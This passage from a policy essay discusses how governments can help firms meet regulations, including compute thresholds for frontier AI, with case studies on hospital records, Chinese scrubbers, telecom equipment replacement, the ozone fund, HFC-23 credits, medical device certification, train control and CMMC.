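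The argument that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms is weak above California's compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training, so a training run at the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. If a safety framework and the tests behind it cost $2 million, that is 1.4% of the computing cost. The argument will get stronger as chips improve and smaller companies can afford such training runs.

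Compute thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them, as Gao and colleagues found among listed companies. A developer that stops at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations avoids all the duties, yet its model is almost as capable as one just over the threshold. Nobody has yet measured whether developers do this.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Relief for small companies mostly affects how they comply. In 2026 the EU extended several of these measures to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies too big to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They get simpler templates for technical documents, more proportionate quality management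 requirements, tailored caps on fines and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision.

A simpler template saves work without necessarily weakening protection. A lower cap on fines is harder to justify for a dangerous system, because it weakens the incentive to take care. Priority access to sandboxes helps little until they exist. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* reports that the political agreement behind the amendment postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027.

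### Lighter duties, or full duties with help

In financial reporting, a company's size indicates risk fairly well, because investors have less to lose in a smaller company. Size is also a guide to some AI harms. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the damage depends partly on how many people use it. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single user could cause a disaster, regardless of the developer's revenue.

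Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues took this view early on in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, and suggested using a large amount of training compute only as an initial way to identify them. Better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute, so they wanted the definition to include other features over time. They also proposed safety standards for these models and considered requiring developers to hold a licence. Some of the paper's 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and large companies have an interest in rules that only they can afford to follow. Subsidising smaller developers could partly address that concern and let a government apply the same standards to everyone.

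Legislators have mostly given small firms lighter duties rather than financial support. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act pays small developers to comply, although SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster. The EU comes closest to a subsidy, because the AI Act gives small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes and requires assessors to charge them lower fees.

As a hypothetical example, suppose full compliance costs a small developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. The spending is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more than $250 million of damage ($2 million ÷ 0.008), whoever pays for it. Exempting 20 such developers would save $40 million a year but lead to about one extra catastrophe every six years, on average.

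Giving small developers full duties and publicly funded help also weakens their incentive to stay small. Under a lighter duty, a developer that outgrows the size threshold takes on the whole cost of compliance at once. If the duty is the same for all sizes, the developer loses only the help, which the government can withdraw gradually as the company grows. But the help costs taxpayers money, and some of it will go to developers that would have complied anyway. It may also keep companies operating that should not be in this business. A developer that still can't make a dangerous model safe after receiving help shouldn't release it.

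Lighter duties for small firms still make sense where the work does little to prevent a disaster. A small developer can file a shorter document, publish less often or deal with a single official. But every developer whose model could cause a catastrophe should meet the same requirements for testing dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting incidents, with public help for those that can't pay.

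A compute threshold will still miss some dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition, including those that optimise how virulent a pathogen is, and thought more targeted rules might suit these models better. Such a model can take far less compute than a leading chatbot, so a small team could build one without coming near the thresholds in California, New York or the EU.

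## Paying part of the cost

When firms lack the money to comply, a government can pay part of their costs. The result depends on details that can look minor when the program is drafted, especially what a firm must do to receive the money.

### The instruments and the choices within them

| Instrument | How the money reaches the firm | Who pays | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A sum before or during the work | Taxpayers | The firm buys equipment and leaves it idle |
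| Tax credit | A lower tax bill after the work | Taxpayers | A firm without profits has no tax bill to reduce |
| Loan | A sum in advance, which the firm repays | Mostly the firm | A firm that can't earn the money back still can't afford to comply |
| Price premium | Extra income on each unit it sells | Customers | The firm collects the premium without doing the work |
| Reimbursement | Repayment of invoices | Taxpayers | A firm short of cash can't start |
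| International fund | Grants for projects in poorer countries | Richer countries | Donors and recipients disagree about which costs count |

Officials then have to decide what share of the cost to cover. A firm that pays half of every extra dollar has a reason to look for a cheaper supplier. Full reimbursement removes that reason, so officials have to check the firm's invoices more closely.

Governments also have to decide when to pay. Paying on purchase gets money to a firm when it needs it, but the government then has to trust the firm to use what it bought. If the government pays only for verified performance, the firm carries that risk and has to find the money first. A reasonable compromise is to pay part on installation and the rest once an inspector has seen the equipment working.

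A cap protects the budget, and an end date discourages firms from delaying the work. A right to recover money from firms that break the conditions is useful only if someone checks on them after paying them.

### Firms that would have acted anyway

Economists call a result additional if it would not have happened without the payment. Suppose a government gives ten firms $20 million each to meet a standard, and six of them would have met it unaided. The government spends $200 million and gets four additional firms, at $50 million each. In general, if each firm receives $s$ and a share $u$ would have acted anyway:

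$$\text{Cost per additional compliance} = \frac{s}{1-u}$$

The cost rises steeply as $u$ approaches one. If nine of the ten firms would have complied unaided, the tenth costs $200 million.

The $120 million was a transfer from taxpayers to the owners of the six firms. Taxpayers could have used it for something else, and raising taxes has its own costs.

A smaller payment can reduce the waste. If $10 million would persuade three of the four reluctant firms, nine firms would take the money and the government would spend $90 million, or $30 million for each firm that would not have complied otherwise. One firm would still not comply, which may be acceptable when the rule covers ordinary pollution but not when it covers laboratories that store dangerous viruses.

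Officials could try to exclude firms that have already ordered the equipment, since those firms didn't need persuading, but firms would then learn to wait for the next scheme before ordering anything.

Under a binding rule, a firm that "would have acted anyway" is one that would have complied by the deadline without a payment. The payment may then mostly lead it to comply sooner, and its value depends on how much harm the earlier compliance prevents.

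### Paying American hospitals to adopt electronic records

In 2008 fewer than 10% of US hospitals had fully electronic records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*. The following year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors that made "meaningful use" of electronic records. To qualify, they had to record certain patient data electronically, report on quality and use several other functions. From 2015, hospitals in the scheme's Medicare part (Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older people) faced financial penalties if they fell short.

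Only some kinds of hospital could receive the money, so health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before payments began and 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

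Growth therefore sped up by 11 points a year among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 among ineligible ones. If growth would have sped up equally in both groups without the programme, the programme added 7.8 points a year, or 39 points over five years, which is about 1,660 hospitals. The government paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion, so each additional adoption cost roughly $12.6 million, while the average payment per eligible hospital was about $4.9 million.

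This estimate is rough. Eligible hospitals knew that penalties were coming, while ineligible ones faced none, so the figures measure the combined effect of the payments and penalties. The two groups also treat different kinds of patients and might have moved at different speeds anyway. Still, growth more than quadrupled when the money arrived, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have affected mainly the eligible hospitals.

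Adoption passed 99% by 2024. AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist* describes a study that found small and rural hospitals were still behind in 2014, the year before the penalties began. The penalties therefore threatened many of the hospitals with the least money to spare.

Besides electronic filing, Congress had wanted doctors to be able to see the old records of patients who arrive from another hospital. *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026), from the US government's health technology office, gives the share of hospitals that could do each part of this exchange.

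| What the hospital does electronically | 2014 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends records | 78% | 91% | 96% |
| Receives records | 56% | 81% | 93% |
| Finds records held elsewhere | 48% | 75% | 94% |
| Adds outside records to its own system | 40% | 71% | 79% |
| All four | 23% | 55% | 76% |

Five years after the Act, most hospitals could send a record, but fewer than a quarter could do everything needed to share one properly. These figures may overstate the programme's success, because a hospital can have a function that its doctors don't use. According to *Hospital interoperability by the numbers*, from Becker's Hospital Review, 71% of hospitals routinely had outside information available when treating patients, but only 42% of clinicians used it.

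The conditions for payment probably explain part of the gap. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that hospitals could succeed by carrying out required processes, such as tracking message volume, without having to show better results. Some people called it a "check the box" programme. Certifiers tested record systems before hospitals installed them, but the evaluations after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

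Evidence on the final goal, better and cheaper care, is mixed. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* summarises earlier research, which found no effect on spending per patient or hospital margins but stronger evidence that electronic records improve safety. In *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?*, Marlow argues that the subsidies largely failed to bring innovation and efficiency to health care. His paper was published by the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets, but the spending research partly supports him. The programme got hospitals to install electronic records quickly but was much less successful at changing how they used them.

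### Chinese power plants that left their scrubbers off

Chinese coal plants also bought scrubbers without fully using them, and the government closed much of that gap within a few months. Scrubbers cost money to run as well as to build, so China let plants that had them sell their electricity at a higher price. The premium was 0.015 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about $2 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and regions with unusually clean or dirty coal could set their own, according to a presentation published by the regional environmental body NEASPEC (2022).

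The share of China's coal power capacity with a scrubber rose from 10% at the end of 2005 to 48% at the end of 2007, according to *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009), which used a list of 712 projects. In each of those two years, China added as much scrubber capacity as the United States had built in three decades. The premium can't explain all of this increase, because the central government had also set a national target for cutting sulphur dioxide and was pressing state-owned power companies to meet it.

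In April 2007, after field inspections, China's environmental agency announced that fewer than 40% of the scrubbers were working reliably and continuously. Some managers had bought them only to satisfy the government and qualify for the premium, so they cared little about quality. Others left theirs off until an inspector was due.

The government changed the terms on 1 July 2007. Every plant with a scrubber had to install continuous monitors and send the readings to the authorities in real time. A plant that ran its scrubber all the time kept the full premium of $2.0 per MWh. The premium shrank with running time, reaching zero at 80%. Below that, the plant paid a penalty, which reached $9.9 per MWh if the scrubber never ran.

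A little algebra shows why the penalty mattered so much. Suppose a plant receives a premium $s$ per MWh, running the scrubber costs $c$, and inspectors catch an idle scrubber with probability $p$. If they do, the plant returns the premium and pays a fine $f$. A plant that runs its scrubber keeps $s - c$, while one that leaves it idle keeps $s - p(s+f)$ on average. Running it is therefore the better choice when:

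$$p > \frac{c}{s+f}$$

With a premium of $2.0, a running cost of $1.8 and no fine, inspectors would have to catch 90% of idle scrubbers. With a fine of $9.9, they would have to catch only about 15%. A plant burning dirtier coal might have a running cost of $3.7. Without a fine, no amount of inspection would make running the scrubber worthwhile for that plant, but with the fine, a 31% chance of detection would be enough.

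Jiangsu, a coastal province with 28 gigawatts of scrubbers, reported that the scrubbers ran 62% of the time in May 2007 and 97% in July. Such a large change in two months is good evidence that the new terms worked, but the fine and the monitors were introduced together, so nobody can separate their effects. Managers caught cheating could also lose their jobs. The July figure is only as reliable as the monitors, a weakness later addressed in research using satellite data. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checked plants' readings against that data.

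A premium suits scrubbers because they cost money to run for as long as the plant operates. A one-off grant would have paid for the equipment but left managers with the same reason to switch it off. For one-time work, such as replacing a piece of equipment, a grant or reimbursement makes more sense.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment with 40% of the money

A 2019 US law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to reimburse telecom companies, many of them small, for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that posed a national security risk. The equipment came from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

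Congress appropriated $1.9 billion before anyone knew the full cost. When companies applied, the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion. It therefore covered only about 39.5% of each company's approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. A carrier with a $10 million project could count on less than $4 million, and had one year from its first payment to finish, according to Industrial Cyber's *FCC's Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks*.

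A carrier in that position can't safely sign a contract for the whole job. It might replace some towers and stop, leaving the suspect equipment in the rest of its network. Companies told the FCC from the start that lack of funding was a particular obstacle, and the FCC reported the same problem to Congress year after year.

Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC borrowed it in March 2025 and raised the allocation for every carrier with two million customers or fewer to 100% of its approved costs. The first payments from the new money went out on 8 May 2025 and gave these carriers another year to finish.

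By 15 June 2026, more than a month after that deadline, carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects (42%) as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others had extensions. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion of claims by the end of May, so it had still paid out less than Congress first appropriated. A government's promise of funding matters even before it pays, because a firm needs to know before it starts that it can afford to finish.

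Even with full funding, carriers faced other obstacles. In their latest reports, about 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Another 15% lacked workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. Carriers stop reporting once they finish, so the rise may be partly because the hardest projects remain. But carriers also complained of more competition for equipment, as one would expect when so many order at once. The FCC doesn't seem to be the bottleneck, since it took about 14 days on average to review a claim in early 2026.

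The programme controls its spending better than its schedule. Reviewers compare invoices with a catalogue of expected prices. They also consider whether the new equipment does more than the old, which makes it harder for a carrier to upgrade its network at public expense. A company that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem must repay everything it has received. The FCC classes less than 0.1% of payments as improper. In May 2026 it proposed fining one recipient $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors in.

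With $1.9 billion, the government could have paid in full for about 38% of the work, starting with the most sensitive networks. This would probably have been better than spreading the money across all carriers, because a half-replaced network keeps much of its risk. But the other carriers would have received nothing, which a legislature may find harder to defend. Collecting estimates before fixing the budget would have been better still.

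In June 2026 the FCC auctioned radio spectrum for $3.572 billion and repaid the Treasury, so taxpayers did not have to fund the loan from general revenue. The public still gave up money it could have spent on something else.

### The fund behind the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop using chemicals such as CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, and many had factories that depended on these chemicals. The treaty gave them more time, as well as money through the Multilateral Fund set up in 1990.

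Countries qualify if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) per person a year when the treaty took effect for them, or at any time up to 1999, according to NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*. Richer countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. For HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that first replaced CFCs, developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013, nine years after richer countries began to cut theirs.

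The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new machinery to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $300,000 on replacing worn-out machines anyway. If the new chemical also costs $100,000 more over the period the Fund covers, the incremental cost is $700,000. The rule is meant to address additionality within each project by excluding what the factory would have spent anyway, but somebody still has to judge how much that was.

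Recipients have a say in those judgements. The Multilateral Fund's procedures gave developing countries the same voting power as industrialised ones, which *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls almost revolutionary. Donors refill the Fund every three years, and past rounds averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 a project. Before adjusting for inflation, that total is about a fifth of what the United States paid its hospitals for electronic records.

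Compliance has been good. The campaign group EIA (2025) found that developing countries were ahead of the HCFC cuts the treaty required, but it was concerned that reported production had exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. Exports might explain some of the gap, but it is still a reason to check countries' figures against other data.

It is difficult to say how much of this the Fund caused. Nearly all developing countries could get its money, so there is no comparison group like the ineligible hospitals. They also had later deadlines, cheaper substitutes that richer countries had already developed, and a treaty that restricts trade with non-members. The Fund probably contributed most at the start, when it gave poorer countries a reason to join.

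Some factories have received, or will receive, funding for two conversions. Many replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. A 2016 amendment to the treaty requires countries to cut HFCs as well. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, factories that have already converted can get funding for the next conversion on the same terms as factories converting for the first time. This is fair to a factory that followed the advice it received, but it is expensive, and it adds to the case against intermediate steps that firms will soon have to undo.

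### Paying factories to destroy a gas they could avoid making

Another climate scheme paid some of the same industry and went badly wrong. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that traps 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, allowed factories in developing countries to destroy the gas and sell the resulting emission credits to buyers in richer countries.

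Buyers paid around $140,000 for each tonne of waste gas destroyed, about 70 times the cost of burning it, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*. At that price, a factory could profit by producing more waste. If a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and its waste gas rises from 2% to 3% of that amount, it can destroy another 100 tonnes and earn about $14 million, at a cost of roughly $200,000.

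*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) used data from the registered projects to check whether factories behaved this way. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, and the amount of HCFC-22 they made seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Some of the reductions that buyers paid for were therefore probably not real, because the gas would never have existed without the payments.

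The scheme also worked against the Montreal Protocol. NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* argues that the payments subsidised HCFC-22 and lowered its price, which discouraged users from switching to something safer. NRDC is a campaign group, but the argument follows from the size of the payments. In 2011 the UN's climate secretariat also set out possible responses to requests for credits from new HCFC-22 factories (UNFCCC 2011).

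Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent* reports that when the European Union moved to ban these credits from its carbon market, an official at the Chinese fund that managed revenue from them warned that factories would stop destroying the gas. Payments that keep firms from doing harm can become close to a ransom. The simplest protection is a legal duty that continues after the payments end.

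These payments did depend on verified performance, since factories had to show how much gas they destroyed. But a factory could destroy more gas by making more, so the payments should have depended on how much gas entered the air for each tonne of refrigerant. Schneider proposed a benchmark that would give no credit for waste gas above a low, fixed ratio to refrigerant output. Paying only the cost of destruction plus a modest margin would also have removed most of the temptation to make extra gas.

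### Conditions under which payment worked

The successful programs paid firms for something they could not easily fake or inflate. Hours of scrubber operation met that test once monitors and inspectors were in place, and a converted refrigerator factory meets it fairly well. Owning a record system was easy to verify but was not enough to meet the goal, and firms could easily inflate the tonnes of HFC-23 they destroyed. Before choosing a measure, officials should ask how a dishonest firm would satisfy it at the lowest cost. Buying security software is a poor measure for a small AI developer, and withstanding an independent team's attempt to steal the model's weights would be a better one.

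Payments also seem to work best when firms that ignore them face a penalty. Hospitals knew that penalties would follow, Chinese plants kept their scrubbers on once leaving them idle became expensive, and the Multilateral Fund accompanied binding national limits. None of these cases shows what the money would have achieved alone, but the scrubbers come close. When there was a premium but no effective penalty, plants across the country installed scrubbers but often didn't run them.

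Payments can be too small or too large. American carriers could not commit to finishing when they were offered 40% of the cost, and refrigerant factories had a reason to make more waste when they were paid 70 times the cost. A sensible starting point is the extra cost of compliance for an efficient firm, minus what that firm can reasonably pay. The full sum should be available before the compliance period starts.

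Even with a well-designed payment, companies can't buy equipment that hasn't been made yet. The carriers' supply problems doubled after the carriers were fully funded. Before paying a whole industry at once, a government should find out what the industry will order, and stagger the deadlines if suppliers can't keep up.

### Whether the public should pay for private risk

Many people object to such payments because the firm chose the risk. A carrier that bought cheap equipment kept the savings for years, and taxpayers covered the cost when the equipment turned out to be dangerous. Kaplow's argument about flood plains applies here too, since firms that expect a bailout will take more risks. Payments are also unfair to a rival that paid more for safer equipment and gets nothing.

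The objection is weaker when the people who pay are responsible for much of the harm, or when the firm could not have known that the rule was coming. Richer countries had used most of the CFCs, so it was reasonable for them to help poorer countries stop using these chemicals. A small American carrier that bought Huawei equipment legally, years before Congress acted, has a fair claim to some help, and a much stronger one than a carrier that kept buying after official warnings.

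Paying can also be justified on practical grounds, whatever the firm deserves. If a dangerous network stays in service because its owner can't afford to replace it, people living near a military base remain exposed to the danger, even if the owner should have paid. The government could shut the network down instead, but in a rural area that may leave people without telephone service.

A government can pay and still leave much of the risk with the firm. It can lend the money, cover only part of the cost, or exclude equipment bought after a published warning. It can also raise the money through a levy on the industry, so that companies that profit from a risky activity pay to make it safer. Careful firms pay the same rate as careless ones unless the levy is higher for firms that create more risk. For a large company, the government could take shares in return for its money and recover some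 of the cost if the company does well.

These terms matter most when the recipients are rich. For example, compensating the owners of chips that lose value under a new rule could send large sums to some of the world's most valuable companies. The six firms in the worked example that would have complied anyway are probably also the richest, so a means test would reduce waste as well as unfairness.

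## Making standards, equipment and assessors available

Some firms have the money to comply and intend to, but can't, because nobody has written the technical standard, built the equipment or trained enough people to check the work. Giving these firms money mostly raises prices, so a regulator has to increase the supply of standards, equipment and assessors, often starting years before the rule takes effect.

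### Estimating the queue

A regulator can estimate in advance how long the last firm will wait for an assessment:

$$\text{Years to clear the queue} = \frac{\text{firms}}{\text{assessors} \times \text{assessments per assessor per year}}$$

If 600 firms need an assessment and 20 assessors can each do 10 a year, assessing them all takes 600 ÷ 200 = 3 years. If firms have one year to comply, 400 will miss the deadline however well they have prepared. Another 20 assessors would halve the time, but only if they could start on the first day.

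| Change | Years until the last firm has its assessment |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 20 more assessors, who start immediately | 1.5 |
| 20 more assessors, who start after a year of training | 2 |
| 20 more assessors, who start after 2.3 years | About 2.7 |
| The original 20 do 15 assessments a year each | 2 |

The European Union took an average of 2.3 years to approve a certifier under its new rules for medical devices. With a delay that long, doubling the number of assessors shortens the queue by only about four months. Helping the existing assessors work 50% faster, for instance by getting firms to submit complete files, does as much as hiring 20 people who need a year of training.

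If certificates last three years, the 600 firms will need 200 assessments a year indefinitely, which is the full capacity of the original 20 assessors. The shortage exists only because every firm needs its first certificate at the same time. Twenty permanent recruits would leave half the workforce idle once the queue had cleared, and people who expect that may not train. The regulator could instead spread the firms' deadlines over three years, starting with the most dangerous firms, and would then need no new assessors.

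The formula assumes that each firm is ready when its turn comes. Many may not be, as under CMMC, so a regulator needs to know both how many firms the rule covers and how many have applied.

### Too few certifiers for medical devices

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. A 2017 regulation made the requirements stricter, and notified bodies needed a new approval to certify devices under it. The regulation took effect in May 2021, but devices certified under the old rules could stay on the market until May 2024 at the latest.

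The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) shows how far behind certification was. Sixteen months before the deadline, the EU had approved 36 notified bodies, and 26 more applications were pending. By October 2022, the notified bodies had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. There were 21,376 old certificates due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. At their current rate, the notified bodies would have issued about 7,000 new certificates by the deadline, and they thought they could finish the work by December 2027.

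A manufacturer without a valid certificate could not put new units on the market, so hospitals might have run short of devices. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The extension covered only devices whose manufacturers had applied for certification by 26 May 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Extended transition period gives medical device industry extra time to comply*. Manufacturers also needed a signed agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024, according to BSI's *MDR Transition Timelines Extended (EU) 2023/607*. By the old deadline, manufacturers now had only to apply for a certificate rather than hold one, which they could do even if the notified bodies were slow.

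The EU also tried to increase the supply of assessments. In August 2022 a group of national regulators listed 19 measures, and by the end of the year they had issued guidance on partly remote audits and removed some obstacles to hiring qualified staff. The Commission postponed the notified bodies' own re-assessments to free up time, and the EU offered them money from its health budget to expand. *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* reported that several critical measures were still pending a year later, and questioned whether the EU was "solely kicking the can down the road".

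The figures since then are better than that criticism suggests. Stange and Julian (2026), in *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices*, report that applications rose from about 13,000 in summer 2023 to more than 26,000 a year later, a period that included the application deadline. The number of certificates grew from 3,900 to 8,900. There were 50 notified bodies by May 2025, though many of the new ones had probably applied before the extension.

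By summer 2024, even at this faster pace, the notified bodies had issued fewer than half the number of certificates that would have expired under the old deadline, so some extension was unavoidable. About 17,000 applications still had no certificate. At 5,000 a year, processing them would take until late 2027, just before the first of the new deadlines.

More notified bodies would have solved only part of the problem. Three-quarters of notified bodies reported that the submissions they received were at most half complete, and most product certifications took more than a year. Stange works for TÜV SÜD, a notified body, and notified bodies have an interest in blaming manufacturers. But many manufacturers waited until the last year to apply, which is consistent with the complaint.

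### Automatic braking on American railways

In 2008 the US Congress required about 41 railroads to install positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015. PTC automatically slows or stops a train that is going too fast or heading for a collision. Much of the technology didn't exist yet, and only a few companies could build it.

GAO's *Positive Train Control*, published in 2015, drew on interviews with 29 railroads. The industry had two suppliers of central servers, two of onboard computers, and three of trackside equipment. The suppliers concentrated on the largest freight railroads. One small railroad couldn't get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. A commuter railroad said that some costs had tripled in recent years, and another received bids four times its estimate.

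PTC also needs radio frequencies. The seven largest freight railroads formed a company to buy licences, and it could lease frequencies to other railroads, but more than half of the commuter railroads still lacked the frequencies they needed in April 2015. The railroads also put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required environmental and historic reviews. The FCC, which regulates radio, asked them to stop in 2013, and the railroads said they lost at least a year before they and the agencies agreed on a faster process. Officials at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, had not anticipated this problem.

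The FRA was itself a possible bottleneck. Each railroad needed the agency to approve its safety plan, which could be more than 5,000 pages long. The FRA had 13 people giving technical support and took about seven months to review the first plan. It hired contractors to help. Two of the four large freight railroads that GAO interviewed complained that the contractors weren't experts, but the FRA disagreed.

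Only five of the 29 railroads expected to have PTC running on their own track by the deadline. In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads that met certain conditions by then, such as having installed the equipment, could finish by the end of 2020. Several railroads had told GAO that their plans would stay the same with or without an extension, so for them it removed the threat of penalties without slowing the work.

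The public remained at risk while it waited for positive train control (PTC). In December 2017, two years after the original deadline, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, killing three passengers and injuring 57 people. According to *Positive Train Control* (Fleming, 2019), US accident investigators counted this among 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented since the 2008 law.

Four railroads finished by the end of 2018, and the FRA gave nearly all the others until 2020. By then the main shortage was of software and people who understood it. Trains often run on another company's track, so the companies' systems had to work together. By March 2019, they did so for only 38 of 227 pairs of companies. A year later, seven of the 12 railroads interviewed for GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) still had trouble with suppliers. One supplier said it was particularly hard to help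 railroads that had started late, because it had already committed its staff to others.

Some solutions were inexpensive. Railroads that used the same type of PTC worked together to address the FRA's comments on a single safety plan, which then became the baseline for the other plans. From 2018, the FRA met regularly with all the railroads, published a list of those likely to miss the deadline, and trained extra inspectors in three regions with a lot of testing left.

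On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles. The core safety functions were in place, but GAO had reported that some railroads would use manual procedures at the boundaries between networks until better software was ready.

The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. This included a loan of nearly $1 billion for New York's commuter lines, according to Metro Magazine's *FRA report finds most railroads will miss PTC deadline*, which also mentions a federal test site in Colorado. The money probably mattered most to commuter railroads. Three of the four that expected to finish on time in 2015 had received state or federal funds, while the large freight railroads didn't mention funding as an obstacle. But money could not have made a working server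 or a radio licence available on time, and commuter railroads with funding still had to wait for the freight companies whose track they used.

### CMMC and its assessors

The phased rollout of CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, was supposed to give assessors time to build capacity. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement in November 2026, followed a year later by government-led assessments for the most sensitive work. All contracts were to come under the programme by November 2028.

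Contractors had reason to doubt these dates. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced the programme in 2020, began reviewing it in early 2021, cut it from five levels to three, and then spent years writing the regulations. A firm that hired assessors in 2020 would have waited five years for the programme to begin.

It is unclear whether the 2026 date would have caused a queue. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* projected that demand would peak at about 16,000 certifications a year as the requirement spread through new contracts. ISI Defense estimated that assessors could have completed 1,496 assessments in February, a rate of about 18,000 a year, but they completed only 125. On these figures, assessors could have handled KLC's peak if firms had spread their applications evenly, but they could not have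 handled the roughly 27,000 assessments a year that 80,000 firms would need to keep their certificates current. Both companies sell CMMC services, and nobody seems to have checked their estimates.

CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that suppliers nevertheless complained to Reuters about long waits for audits. ISI attributes the waits to so many firms being unprepared that assessors spent their time on advice and practice assessments. If so, the Pentagon could have shortened the waits more by helping firms prepare than by approving more assessors.

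Contractors already had some free help. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) lists services from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Project Spectrum, all of which stayed open after the suspension. According to Verna's *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* (2026), the NSA also pays for a service that blocks connections to known malicious websites. Verna works for Akamai, which makes the service. A small contractor can use such a service immediately, but it covers only a few of the 110 security requirements. Project Spectrum's registration figures don't measure how many of its users went on to meet the standard.

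The Pentagon has not cancelled the programme, but the July memos suspended all the remaining milestones "until further notice", so assessors couldn't tell when the demand they had hired for would arrive. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and that over half supported the suspension. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

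Some demand remains, because large contractors can require certificates from their suppliers. In the Redspin survey that MeriTalk covered, only 10.6% of subcontractors said the companies above them had paused their CMMC requirements. But 20.3% of respondents had paused spending on certification. If assessors leave for other work, the Pentagon may face a worse shortage when it brings the requirement back. The paper on UK medical devices makes a similar point about notified bodies, which need stable rules to expand.

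### The AI law that arrived before its standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure things like accuracy and human oversight, but it states these requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards turn them into technical specifications, and regulators presume that a system built to those standards complies with the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cooley (2026) explains that the key standards were not ready, so companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance.

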